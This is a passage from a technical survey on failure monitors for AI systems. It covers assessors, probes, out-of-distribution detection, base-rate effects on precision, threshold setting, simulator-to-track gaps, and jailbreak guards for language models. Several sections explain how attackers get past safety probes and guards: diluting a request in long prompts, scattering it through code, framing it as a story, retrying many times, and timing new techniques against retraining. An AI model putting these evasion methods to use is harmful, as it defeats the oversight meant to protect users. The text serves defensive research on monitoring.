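In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell old faces from young ones using data in which most old faces were men and most young faces were women. Older women and younger men made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images that the method flagged. This figure doesn't measure what share of errors the method flagged, or what share of flagged images were errors. CLIP also embeds text, so Jain and colleagues could look up the caption that lies furthest in the direction of failure, which lets a person check what the score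 has picked up. The method depends on errors that have something in common, because isolated errors do not share a direction.

### Assessors

An *assessor* is a model trained on another model's test results to predict whether that model will succeed on a new item. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built assessors for 15 language models. They wrote rubrics for 18 demands that a question can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each demand. A nineteenth number recorded how hard the answer is to guess. For each model, they trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to predict success from these 19 numbers.

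Zhou and colleagues compared this with two assessors that work from the text of the question: a random forest that used word embeddings and a fine-tuned language model. The table gives the average AUROC across 15 models, with more accurate models weighted more heavily.

| Questions used for testing | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
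| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the assessors were about equally accurate, though fine-tuning took 300 GPU-hours per model and the demand-based forest took four seconds. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the embedding-based assessor did no better than chance. The demand-based assessor's score fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for the reasoning model o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the decline to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models to get wrong. That shortage matters more now, because today's models are far stronger than any of the 15.

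Microsoft's *ADeLe*, published after the work appeared in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 paper's AUROCs are close to that figure for familiar tasks (0.88 and 0.87) but fall to 0.83 and 0.82 for benchmarks left out of training.

Predictability has little value by itself, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (2025) therefore scores a language model and its assessor as a pair. One of its measures is the share of questions the pair can accept while keeping the error rate on them within a tolerance, such as 5%.

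Other researchers predict success from the model's activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations after the model had processed a question but before it began to answer. Linear probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of knowledge questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains similar probes and includes, as a useful check, a predictor that uses only the number of words in the prompt, since a probe that only detects long questions could score well on a benchmark where long questions are harder. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes beat the best linear ones in all three models it tested. A single direction, like the one Jain and colleagues used, therefore captures much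 but not all of the signal.

These assessors and probes predict whether a model will get an answer right, so a correct answer to a question about making a weapon counts as a success. To predict misuse, developers would need to train them on different labels. Zhou and colleagues encourage others to extend the rubrics to safety.

### Novelty is a poor substitute for failure

Many monitors flag inputs that look unlike the training data, an approach called *out-of-distribution detection* or novelty detection. Developers can build such a monitor without finding any failures. For example, one of the monitors that Dario and colleagues built for runway images measures brightness, saturation, edges and a statistic of visual complexity. It flags any image for which one of these values is extreme compared with the training set.

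Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly, so flagging it is a false alarm, and may fail on a familiar one, which a novelty detector will miss. Novelty also has no clear boundary. When the researchers brightened a set of test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, and none of these drops marks the point at which the images became novel.

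They then simulated a perfect novelty detector for two networks, using the known labels of 27 test sets. When the novel images showed classes the network had never learned, the detector typically still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed more when the novel images were blurred, brightened or pixelated versions of familiar ones, or when someone had altered them to fool the network.

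The share of errors a novelty detector catches also depends on how often novel inputs arrive. Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every novel image wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,500 errors, or 95%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 novel ones, it catches 100 of 600, or 17%.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared confidence scores from several research fields on six image datasets. They evaluated each score by calculating the error rate among the cases with the highest confidence, averaged over every possible cutoff. None of the methods from the literature beat simple softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures.

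One of the novelty scores tested measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the known classes. On wildlife photographs, the average error rate was 18.8% with this score and 8.6% with softmax confidence. For a classifier of everyday objects and animals, the novelty score also did worse on corrupted images (1.6% against 1.0%), but it did better when many images showed unknown classes from another dataset (18.5% against 20.8%).

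*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison with 22 scores. Simple probability scores again did best at detecting ordinary errors. For novel images, the best type of score depended on the network and on how far the images were from its training data. Two later papers draw similar conclusions from the literature. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods optimised for novelty generally do worse at detecting failures, and *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple baselines. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the standard methods are badly suited even to detecting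 novelty.

Most of this evidence comes from image classification, but it gives any developer a reason to compare a new trust score with the system's own confidence before adopting it. A novelty detector is still useful alongside a failure predictor because it may catch inputs of a kind that the failure search never produced. If developers know which failure matters most, they can train the failure predictor on it. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for object detectors, using labels that record whether the detector missed a person.

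### What an alarm means when failures are rare

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct. The table shows the precision of a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate when it processes a million cases.

| Failure rate | Failures | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
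| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

The monitor and its operating point are the same in every row, so the share of alarms that are correct changes only because the failure rate does. A developer who tests on equal numbers of failures and harmless cases could correctly report 99% precision, while the people who review alarms in use find that more than 99% of them are false.

Developers with a rough estimate of the failure rate can calculate an upper limit on a monitor's precision without any labeled data from deployment. Precision cannot exceed the failure rate divided by the share of cases the monitor flags, even if the monitor catches every failure. The guard that Cunningham and colleagues ran on real traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. If one query in 10,000 was harmful, at most a fifth of those flags were correct.

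The monitor in the table would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be correct at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It is often easier to approach that precision with a cascade, in which a second monitor examines every case the first one flags. If the second monitor is equally good and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to 47% while recall drops to 90%. The gain is smaller if the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

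### Correcting a score for a new failure rate

A score that estimates the probability of failure has the same problem, because the estimate reflects how common failures were in the data used to build it. Developers can correct it with *odds*, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure for a particular input are the product of two numbers:

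(how many times more common such inputs are among failures than among harmless cases) × (the overall odds of failure).

Only the second number changes with the failure rate. If *r* is the failure rate in the test data and *r′* the rate in use, then

odds in use = odds on the test data × [*r′*/(1 − *r′*)] / [*r*/(1 − *r*)].

If a monitor built on balanced data gives an input a score of 0.9, the uncorrected odds of failure are 0.9/0.1 = 9. Half the cases in that data are failures, so *r*/(1 − *r*) is 1. If one case in 10,000 fails in use, *r′*/(1 − *r′*) is 1/9,999. The corrected odds are then 9/9,999, which is a probability of about 0.09%. The input is still roughly nine times as likely to fail as an average one, but it will almost certainly not fail.

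The correction does not change the order of the scores, so it cannot make a monitor better at telling failures from harmless cases. It does show that the original score must be 0.9999 for the corrected probability to be 50%.

Jaeger and colleagues found that computers often round a softmax confidence very close to 1 to exactly 1, so the most confident answers can no longer be ranked against each other. On one dataset, calculating the confidence with 64-bit numbers instead of the usual 32-bit ones raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95, without changing the network.

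The formula also requires a *calibrated* score, meaning, for example, that 90% of the test cases with a score of 0.9 fail. Zhou and colleagues' demand-based assessor had an average calibration error of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks. An error of 1 point is negligible if a model fails half the time, but it is 100 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

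Finally, the formula assumes that failures look the same in both settings, as do harmless cases, and that only their proportions may differ. A search that favours certain failures breaks this assumption, as do attackers who change their methods. Suppose 45% of the harmful prompts in a balanced test set contain coded text, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. A prompt with coded text then gets a score of 45/50, or 0.9. If only 9% of harmful prompts in use contain coded text, such a prompt is 1.8 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, rather than the nine times the formula implies. Its true probability is 0.018%, a fifth of what the formula gives.

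### How much a perfect test result proves

Suppose a monitor catches all *n* failures in a test, none of which its developers used to build it. If its true miss rate is *m* and the failures are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *m* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the miss rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Catching 300 out of 300 failures supports a claim of 99% recall, but a claim of 99.9% would require catching all of about 3,000. If the monitor misses one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

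The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 independent harmless cases with no alarms. Harmless cases are usually easier to collect than independent failures.

Variants of one failure are not independent, since a monitor that catches one will probably catch the rest. Lee and colleagues found 28 failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but these came from only 10 starting encounters. If a monitor caught all 28 and they were independent, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 10%. If the monitor always catches either all or none of the failures from an encounter, there are effectively only 10 failures, and the bound is 26%. On the same assumption, the bound for six jailbreak strategies, the number Peng and colleagues used, is 39%, even if the monitor catches a thousand variants of each.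 The degree of dependence is usually between these extremes, but a test without misses provides no data for estimating it.

Developers can get a more realistic estimate by holding out whole families of failures:

1. Group the failures by what they have in common, such as the starting encounter, the runway, the jailbreak strategy or the underlying cause.
2. Put each family entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.
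3. Build the monitor and set its threshold without the test families, then measure its recall on each of them.
4. Repeat with different families held out, and report the worst result along with the average.

How the data is split can greatly affect how good an assessor looks. Zhou and colleagues tested an embedding-based assessor that seemed nearly as good as the others until they held out whole benchmarks.

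Recall on held-out families estimates the monitor's recall on new kinds of failure. Its recall on new variants of known families will usually be higher, so developers should report both. The estimate for new families assumes that future ones will resemble those the search found, but attackers have good reason to look for ones that don't.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Once a score is a calibrated probability for the conditions of use, the threshold follows from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let *p* be the corrected probability of failure, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. An alarm is worthwhile when

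*p* ≥ *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The table applies this to a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The last column gives the threshold as the equivalent score from a monitor built on balanced data.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Alarm if the corrected probability is at least | Equivalent score on balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.909 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.500 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.091 |

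The usual threshold of 0.5 on balanced data is therefore right only if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the input with a score of 0.9 falls just below the alarm threshold. A conformal threshold, like the one for the taxiing aircraft, is instead set to reach a chosen recall, regardless of how bad false alarms are.

If a score is not calibrated, developers can still compare thresholds by their measured false-positive rates and recall. For example, a monitor might have a false-positive rate of 1% and recall of 90% at one threshold, and 5% and 97% at a lower one. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, lowering the threshold catches 7 more failures in 10,000 cases and adds 396 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 57 times as bad as a false alarm. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, lowering it catches 7 more failures in a million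 cases and adds about 40,000 false alarms, so a miss has to be more than about 5,700 times as bad. Dario and colleagues report the share of dangerous images that a monitor misses separately from the share of safe images that it rejects, which lets each operator decide how to weigh the two errors.

These calculations assume that an alarm always prevents the failure. If the fallback works only half the time, an alarm avoids only half the expected loss from a miss, so developers should halve *M*, which raises the threshold. They should also count every burden of a false alarm in *F*, including the chance that the fallback itself causes harm, for example by stopping an aircraft on a runway that another is about to use.

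## When inputs in use differ from those tested

Developers set a monitor's threshold using its false-positive rate and recall on test inputs. Both can change when the inputs do, even if the guarded model stays the same. A monitor trained in a simulator may have to work with a real camera. Ordinary users may paste prompts a thousand times longer than those in the test set, and attackers may switch to techniques that the testers never saw.

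### From the simulator to the physical vehicle

Most failure maps for vehicles come from simulators, because real crashes are dangerous and expensive. Even the runways that were new to the taxiing monitor came from the same flight simulator as the others. A monitor trained on simulator data learns which situations are dangerous in the simulator, and some of what it learns will be wrong for the physical vehicle.

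Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked such labels with a full-size car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The car failed if its centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's. In a simulator built from a detailed scan of the test site, the car failed about 2% of 1,294 tests. The researchers then chose seven tests and ran them 23 times on the real track, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

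Eight of these runs used the two tests that had failed in simulation. Five of the eight (62.5%) also failed on the track, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The other five tests had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 runs (93.3%) were safe on the track. With so few runs, the true share of failures that carry over could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if the eight runs were independent.

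When failures are rare, the 6.7% of simulated-safe tests outside the 93.3% matters a great deal. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 simulated cases are failures and that 125 of them also fail in reality. If 6.7% of the 9,800 simulated-safe cases fail in reality too, they add about 650 failures, all labeled "safe". That is probably too pessimistic, because the researchers chose most of their safe tests from close to the failures. But even a rate of 1% would add 98 real failures. A monitor that reproduced the simulator's labels perfectly would then catch 125 of 223 failures on the physical car, a recall of 56%.

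One remedy is to label near misses in the simulator as dangerous too, though this causes more false alarms. Distance from the pedestrian may not be enough to identify them. In the one test that was safe in simulation but failed on the track, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, further than in one of the tests chosen as robustly safe. However, tests with similar settings had failed. A developer could therefore label each test using the results of similar tests as well as its own.

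Some of the gap came from the track equipment. The researchers had to start the dummy by hand after a countdown, and in five runs of the same test the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. When they used the timings measured on the track in the simulator, the simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope well. Fremont and colleagues identified likely causes for the six unsafe track runs. Four were planning errors, in which the car alternated between yielding and overtaking. The car failed to detect the pedestrian for a second or more in only one run, so a monitor that checks only for missed detections could have caught at most one of the six.

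Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, ran many more tests, using a 1:16 scale model car and a simulated copy of the car and its track. They trained three types of steering network separately for each setting, so the networks they compared had the same design but different weights. They then distorted the camera images with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths each. Of 285 pairs of physical and simulated laps, 58% had equally severe outcomes, the physical car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%.

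The causes of failure also differed. When the researchers changed the contrast, brightness or saturation, the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the track, but the physical cars completed only 7 of 45. A monitor trained on the simulated laps would therefore underestimate the risk from bad lighting. When the researchers reduced the image quality by compression and similar effects, the physical cars did slightly better, with 35 clean laps compared with 30. Image patterns designed to fool the networks were never more effective on the physical car than in the simulator, and were less effective in 16 of 36 comparisons.

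A score can also shift when a monitor is moved from a simulator to a physical vehicle. Stocco and colleagues measured each network's uncertainty by recomputing the steering angle several times with random parts of the network switched off, then calculating how much the results varied. Uncertainty was higher on the physical car for all three types of network, though the difference was negligible for one. A threshold set in the simulator would therefore raise too many false alarms. Developers can correct the false-positive rate with recordings of normal driving, which are easy to get, but they need failures of the physical car to measure recall.

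Uncertainty measured in simulation helped predict which laps would fail in reality. Of the 86 laps that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the physical track. The researchers flagged every lap whose simulated uncertainty was above the median, which caught 21 of the 25 failures (84% recall) but also flagged 21 of the 61 laps that went well (a 34% false-positive rate). Those rates would be poor for a monitor on the road, but they are good enough for choosing which tests to repeat physically. Repeating only the flagged laps would have halved the number of physical tests.

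### When two simulators disagree

Developers can rarely repeat thousands of tests on a track, but they can repeat them in a second simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, by testing a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The researchers ran the same search in both, using simple scenes made as similar as possible. Each search produced 400 scenarios. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car came close to the pedestrian and the system failed to detect them.

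Of the 236 unsafe scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC, 89.8% were also unsafe in PreScan, but only 34.1% of the 229 found in PreScan were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In most of the PreScan scenarios that were not unsafe in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian moved differently there and never came close enough for the scenario to count as unsafe. In 45 others they came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The search found about the same number of failures in both simulators, so someone comparing only the totals would have concluded that the simulators agreed well.

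The researchers also trained a decision tree on each set of results, much as Jodat and colleagues learned if-then rules from their tests. The main sign of danger was a car speed above about 19 metres per second in PreScan, but a combination of the pedestrian's direction and walking speed in Pro-SiVIC. The only rule that both sets of results supported was that every scenario with the car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) or more was unsafe. That high-speed rule is more likely to hold on a road than a monitor built from either tree, which would mostly reflect one simulator.

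Developers can search for failures that do not depend on the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) tested three lane-keeping systems in three simulators and counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all of them. When the search used one simulator, an average of 47% of the failures it found were valid. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every candidate road in two simulators and favoured roads on which the car strayed from the lane by similar amounts in both. Running a separate search in each simulator and combining the results gave 65%.

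Running every test twice takes a lot of computation, so Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which roads the simulators would disagree about, and skipped those roads. The search typically found more valid failures with the classifier. The same classifier could be useful in a monitor. If two simulators disagree about a situation, neither label is reliable, and a cautious developer could have the monitor treat the situation as dangerous until someone tests it physically. Agreement between simulators is still weaker evidence than a track test, because all the simulators may leave out the same thing, such as the delay between a steering command and the movement of the wheels.

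### Longer prompts and ordinary traffic

A language model's test prompts can be very different from those it receives in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short, and only 41 were conversations with several turns. Users can send Gemini up to about a million tokens, for example by pasting in a whole codebase. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, each made by adding code to a short request.

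The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm if the average is above 0. In a prompt with 50 harmful and 50 ordinary tokens, the average is 1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. If the same 50 harmful tokens are in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, close to the −1 it would be without them, so the probe raises no alarm.

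An *attention probe* gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant. If *vⱼ* is the score of token *j* and *aⱼ* is its relevance, the probe computes

(the sum of exp(*aⱼ*) × *vⱼ*) / (the sum of exp(*aⱼ*)).

Giving harmful tokens more weight only delays the problem until prompts get longer. If each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens have 99% of the total weight in the short prompt but about 0.6% in the long one, so the weighted average falls from 3.95 to −0.97.

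The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. Adding ordinary text does not lower this maximum. In the example, some window consists entirely of harmful tokens, so the score is 4 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 900,000.

The drawback is that a long prompt has more windows that could set off a false alarm. If a harmless window exceeds the threshold once in ten million times, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 9% chance. The effect can be much larger in practice. One tested probe, which used the highest-scoring single tokens, flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones at the same threshold. Averaging over ten tokens reduces this problem because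 one odd token has less influence.

The table shows error rates in percent for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when instructed to classify each prompt. The researchers set the probes' thresholds using only short prompts, and gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a miss.

| Test set | Simple average | Attention probe | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
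| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions, short | 11.4 | 10.1 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security questions, several turns | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
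| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red teaming | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The attention probe caught 90% of short attacks but only 12% of long ones. A developer who tested only short prompts would have had little reason to prefer the window probe, which was only slightly better on short attacks and raised more false alarms on ordinary short prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but it was 22 times as expensive to train.

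Windows work here because each long attack contains one compact harmful request. If an attacker scattered the request through the codebase, as some of Cunningham and colleagues' red teamers did with other material, there might be no ten-token window that looks harmful. Conversations pose a milder version of this problem, because the harm may emerge only over several turns. The window probe missed 26% of conversational attacks, about twice as many as Flash did.

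The probe and Flash make different mistakes, and the probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run, so Kramár and colleagues combined them in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts that score in between.

In the best version, Flash decided about 8% of cases, although an appendix puts the share at about 3%. The researchers compared methods by a weighted average error rate, using the same weights as for their thresholds. This rate was 2.6% for the probe alone, 2.0% for Flash alone, and lower for the combination. The improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The researchers also plotted results by trying many thresholds on the test data, which may make the combination look a little better than it would be in use.

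None of this helped much against attackers who adapt. For the automated red teaming set, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request as part of a story, and the window probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests. In a separate experiment, an attacking model had up to ten turns and learned after each one whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. This feedback was of little use, since repeating the first attempt ten times worked at least as well. After the researchers optimised the attacker's instructions, a single attempt succeeded 26% of the time. If that chance were the same for every request, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 95% of the time. The real figure is lower because some requests are harder than others, but a monitor that judges each prompt separately still gives a persistent attacker many chances.

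Google has since used these findings to deploy probes for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues recommend supplementing the probes with user-level measures. Repeated attempts are easier to notice across a user's prompts than in any single prompt.

### Attacks that change from month to month

Attackers change their methods even when they know nothing about a monitor, because different jailbreaks become popular over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated between February and December 2023. They fine-tuned a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month's prompts, then left it unchanged. Over the following nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

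The obvious remedy is to have people label new prompts every week and retrain the detector, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues instead used *self-training*, in which the detector supplies its own labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developers train a detector on them.
2. During the next week, the detector labels every new prompt as a jailbreak or harmless.
3. The developers add these prompts to the training data, treat the labels as correct, and train a new detector.
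4. The new detector takes over for the following week, and the process repeats from step 2.

A detector can learn from its own labels when a new attack keeps features it already recognises. Suppose a new jailbreak keeps most of the wording of an old one but adds a different role for the chatbot to play. The detector recognises the old wording and labels the prompt correctly. Retraining on that label teaches it that the new role is also a sign of a jailbreak, so it can recognise a later version that keeps the role but drops the old wording. If an attacker changes both at once, the detector labels the prompt harmless, and retraining teaches it to accept similar prompts.

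At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. Retraining on human labels did no better. This advantage disappears quickly under less favourable conditions, as the table shows. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give miss rates.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False-positive rate | Fixed detector | Own labels | Human labels throughout |
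|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| One month | Weekly, final layer only | 1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 0.1 |

With human labels, retraining every two months was enough. With its own labels, the detector had to be accurate from the start and updated often, because the jailbreaks must not change beyond what it can recognise between updates. Self-training made the results worse in the last row, where the researchers kept most of the language model fixed and retrained only a classifier on top of it. Results also got worse when, to save money, they retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least sure about. Its miss rate at a 1% false-positive rate was 2.2%, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was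 never retrained.

The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it would be today. Piet and colleagues built about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from templates rather than collecting them from real use. They took 76 templates from a website where users voted on them, drew ten a day according to their votes, and inserted a different harmful request each time. The same templates therefore recur for weeks or months, which gives the detector many chances to learn them. All the data are from 2023, each attack is a single message, and the researchers assume that attackers do not try to get around the detector. An attacker who knew about the weekly retraining could save a new technique until it was very different from anything in the training data.

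To catch such jumps, the researchers built a second monitor that tests what a prompt does instead of what it looks like. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it contains. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small chatbot. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It doesn't classify a harmful question without a jailbreak this way, because the small chatbot will usually refuse the new requests.

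At a false-positive rate of 1%, this monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, fewer than the self-trained detector caught. It did much better than that detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from the dataset, catching 51% and 79% of those that had produced harmful answers, compared with 10% and 14%. Many of its misses occurred because the language model could not separate the jailbreak from the request when part of the prompt was nonsense.

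Such a monitor is too slow and expensive to check every prompt, and it starts only after the chatbot has produced a harmful answer. It is best used to alert human analysts to new techniques. This could supply the first successful examples that Peng and colleagues' rapid response depends on. It would not find jailbreaks written for a single harmful request, since these do not work with the other ten.

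### Known prompts and new ones

Many developers use a ready-made guard and rely on its published test results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten such guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. The most accurate guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

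Qwen3Guard's drop is far too large to be chance, since the margin of error on the new prompts is about 8 points. One possible cause is that the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in its training data. Young considers this plausible but cannot prove it. The new prompts are also harder. Most of the public ones ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones present the request as business or research. In one, the user claims to work for a supplier and asks how to access the company's supplier database. This could be the start of a fraud, but a real supplier might ask the same thing, and a guard that lets it through may simply be following a different policy.

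The new prompts also include a smaller share of harmless cases, only 10 of 145 compared with more than a third of the public prompts. This difference hardly affects the result for Qwen3Guard. According to the study's totals, it classified about 90% of the harmful public prompts correctly but only about a third of the harmful new ones. By the same calculation, Granite-Guardian classified about half of the harmful prompts correctly in both sets, so most of its small loss may come from the change in mix.

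A guard that flags almost anything does well on a test where nearly all the prompts are harmful, so Granite-Guardian's small loss does not show that it is the more robust guard. The two guards with the smallest losses, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and Meta's LlamaGuard-3-1B, also made the most mistakes on harmless prompts. Each got more than a third of them wrong, while none of the other guards got more than 12% wrong. In 11% of its responses, Granite-Guardian also answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it was supposed to block.

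To compare guards fairly, a developer would set each guard's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on harmless prompts from the intended users, then measure recall on new attacks. Peng and colleagues similarly held the refusal rate fixed. The new attacks should come from people who have not seen the guards' training data, and the developer should replace them regularly, because attacks are no longer new once they are published.

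## When retraining moves or hides the failures

A monitor can also become stale when developers update the model, even if the inputs stay the same. The update may make the failure map wrong without shifting the monitor's signal.

### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is an input that the old model handled and the new one fails on, such as a starting position from which the retrained taxiing network did worse than the old one. A *positive flip* is an input that the old model failed on and the new one handles.

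Suppose testers run the same 1,000 inputs through both versions of a model. The counts are invented.

| | New model fails | New model succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Old model succeeds | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The update reduces failures from 100 to 80, but the old failure map contains only 50 of these 80, or 62.5%, and half of its 100 entries are obsolete. Suppose a monitor built from this map caught 90 of the 100 old failures. If it still catches 45 of the 50 that remain but only 6 of the 30 new ones, its recall has dropped from 90% to 64%.

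The harm from obsolete entries depends on what the monitor guards. An aircraft that slows down for a view its new network can handle loses time unnecessarily. A chatbot's guard that blocks a jailbreak the new model would have refused anyway does little harm, because few honest users send jailbreaks.

Testers can find negative flips only if they also keep the inputs that the old model passed. The update cut the failure rate by a fifth, but testers who rerun just the 100 known failures will see the new model fail 50 of them and may conclude that the rate halved.

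### How many failures survive an update

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" and measured negative flips in image classifiers. They mostly used ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives percentages. The first three columns come from their results, and the last two are calculated from those.

| Update | Old error rate | New error rate | Negative flips, share of all images | New model's errors that are new | Old model's errors that are gone |
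|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, trained again | 30.2 | 30.3 | 6.4 | 21 | 21 |
| Larger network | 30.2 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 19 | 31 |
| Twice as many training images | 28.6 | 23.7 | 4.0 | 17 | 31 |
| Twice as many classes | 19.3 | 23.7 | 8.1 | 34 | 19 |

Retraining the same design on the same images hardly changed the error rate, but about a fifth of the errors were on different images. A stable error rate is therefore no evidence that a failure map is still right. Doubling the number of classes caused the most negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the new one got wrong), even though the tests covered only the original classes.

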